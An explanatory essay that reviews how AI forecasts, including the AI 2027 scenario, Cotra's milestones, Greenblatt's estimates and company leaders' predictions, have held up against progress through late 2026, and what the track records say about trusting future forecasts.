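Mathematics was well ahead. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which completed her easier task. Her harder task was to write a paper good enough for a top journal, and she thought AI had achieved this in spirit by proving new theorems. Others replied that AI still couldn't explain the proofs well enough to write the paper. A Claude model had also finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play.

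Cotra could find no documented case of an agent planning a birthday party for about 20 guests, one of her easier tasks, and planning a 100-guest wedding was clearly out of reach. Overall, though, she judged that AI was passing her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for much more advanced AI, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

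### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions, so its authors can check it against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo express each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace. At 50%, a change that takes six months in the scenario takes a year in reality. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65%, based on an average across categories such as revenue and benchmarks. Weighting every prediction equally would have given 75%, but they considered that a worse guide.

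Individual results varied widely:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading companies.
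- **Time horizons:** The pace was 104% or 66%, depending on which of two curves is used, because the graph first published with the scenario contained an error.

The weakest result was for uplift, AI's speedup of research and programming. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that it was only 17% of the prediction, and objected that the overall 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The low grade is arguably unfair. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained to a reader that the scenario predates a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The scenario therefore started from too high an estimate for early 2025, and actual uplift was catching up with that estimate for the rest of the year.

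A preliminary update in July raised the estimated overall pace to about 75%, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90% in August. The August figure may be higher partly because they stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. But revenue was clearly ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

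The authors also graded the story itself and thought its account of automated coding in early 2026 was very accurate. They graded the section on mid-2026 lower because China had not merged its AI projects or given them the priority the story described.

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten, whose author also worked on *AI 2027*, calls it remarkably accurate. The scenario predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

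The group converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by that pace. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding about 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, it would take 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, until the summer of 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028. The method assumes a constant pace, but in November the group concluded that the pace had changed.

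### Behind the scenario, but accelerating sooner

That November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, if METR's findings at Anthropic were right. This is compatible with a pace below 100%, because the claim concerns only how much AI was speeding up its own development, while the grades average many measures of how far AI has come since April 2025.

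METR's findings implied a speedup from AI of about 1.7 times, a level the scenario reaches around April 2027. If the broad measures continued at 75% of the scenario's pace until November 2026, they had covered about 14 of its first 19 months. AI would then have been about five months behind the scenario in general progress and five months ahead in its contribution to research.

The change was still abrupt, since uplift had been among the worst results in August. Some of the change probably reflects better measurement, because METR used Anthropic's internal data, while the earlier grades relied on rough estimates of how much faster people worked. At the low end of METR's range, the five-month lead would shrink or disappear.

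Assessments of a forecast's accuracy can change within months, as Lifland's view of his own record did. When the scenario came out, his model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder, by December 2028. He didn't fully trust the model, so he forecast 2030. In August 2026 he was glad he had chosen the later date, because it looked more accurate. But by November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an even harder milestone, to arrive in 2027.

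### Forecasts that were too fast

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. With progress that fast, the best 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, by METR's estimate at the time.

Greenblatt then cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. One reader asked whether Greenblatt was inferring too much from a single model, which OpenAI might have designed mainly to be cheap to run.

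In hindsight the cut looks too large. METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon passed eight hours in February 2026, only six months after the date in his fast case. He had also expected a two-week horizon around the start of 2028, and models had reportedly reached one week by November 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%, higher than it was before GPT-5, although he warned that these guesses were unstable.

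Company leaders have made bolder claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September 4, 2026. Only one came true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
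- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025.

The fourth was an older forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

One success in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that leaders were slightly too optimistic, partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, whereas Todd asked how late it was. The ledger also covers only the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most of what these leaders say. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, so Amodei's prediction was perhaps several months early for his own company and further off for others. Whether Altman was wrong depends on what "join the workforce" means. By September 2025, customers were paying for Claude Code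 at a rate of more than $500 million a year, but more as a tool for programmers than as a replacement for them. Musk missed by much more. Almost a year after his deadline, none of the six models Epoch AI tested met Epoch's standard for ordinary employees.

Anthropic's most ambitious forecast reaches its deadline soon. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but its poor results on research design and other work that is hard to check suggest that it will take longer to do so in most disciplines.

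As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests assuming that whatever leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. A six-month forecast would then be off by at most a year. If Demis Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years could also take up to three times as long, the range would run from late 2028 to late 2035. Todd tested the rule only on short forecasts, so there is no evidence that it works over several years.

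### How far a good record carries

On questions about software and mathematics over the next year or so, people who extrapolated the faster trend seen since 2024 have earned more trust than superforecasters or the average AI researcher. Their record is much weaker evidence about broad autonomy, because most scored questions come from the areas where AI improves fastest. Those questions are easier to score. Forecasters can check a benchmark result or a company's revenue in minutes, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for how well agents run a hiring process.

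Before the current boom, Metaculus ran a tournament that offered money for accurate forecasts about AI. Open Philanthropy analyzed the results and found that participants had also underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures.

Some predictions are too vague to score. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre's statement that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. No event would show that he was wrong. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that a company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check whether a company makes that claim, but it could do so without having AGI.

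The forecasts also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three results fell within his range and two were far above it. Two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance. Many other forecasters also forecast too low, which is better evidence of a real bias. But gains from reinforcement learning raised scores in both mathematics and programming, so much of the record may reflect a single failure to anticipate those gains.

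Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. Suppose one person gives a 15% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and another gives 30%. If it doesn't happen, someone who had trusted them equally should favor the first by only 55 to 45, because the first gave that outcome 85% and the second 70%. If it does happen, they should favor the second by two to one. Either way, a single result after years of waiting would be weak evidence about which of them to believe on the next question.

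People also tend to be overconfident, whichever side they take. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On how well the best AI would do in a programming contest by 2027, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no more than half of them could be right. He found similar overconfidence on every question.

Forecasters learn from their mistakes, so the next forecast won't necessarily underestimate the pace of progress just because earlier ones did. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two errors at the end of 2025. Anyone who moves a forecast even earlier to make up for past underestimates, when it has already been revised, may be correcting the same error twice.

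The November revisions could turn out to be an overcorrection of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with their direction and thought many people should have made them months earlier. But he worried that some were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, even though small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can move the date a great deal. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and advised people to prepare for either outcome.
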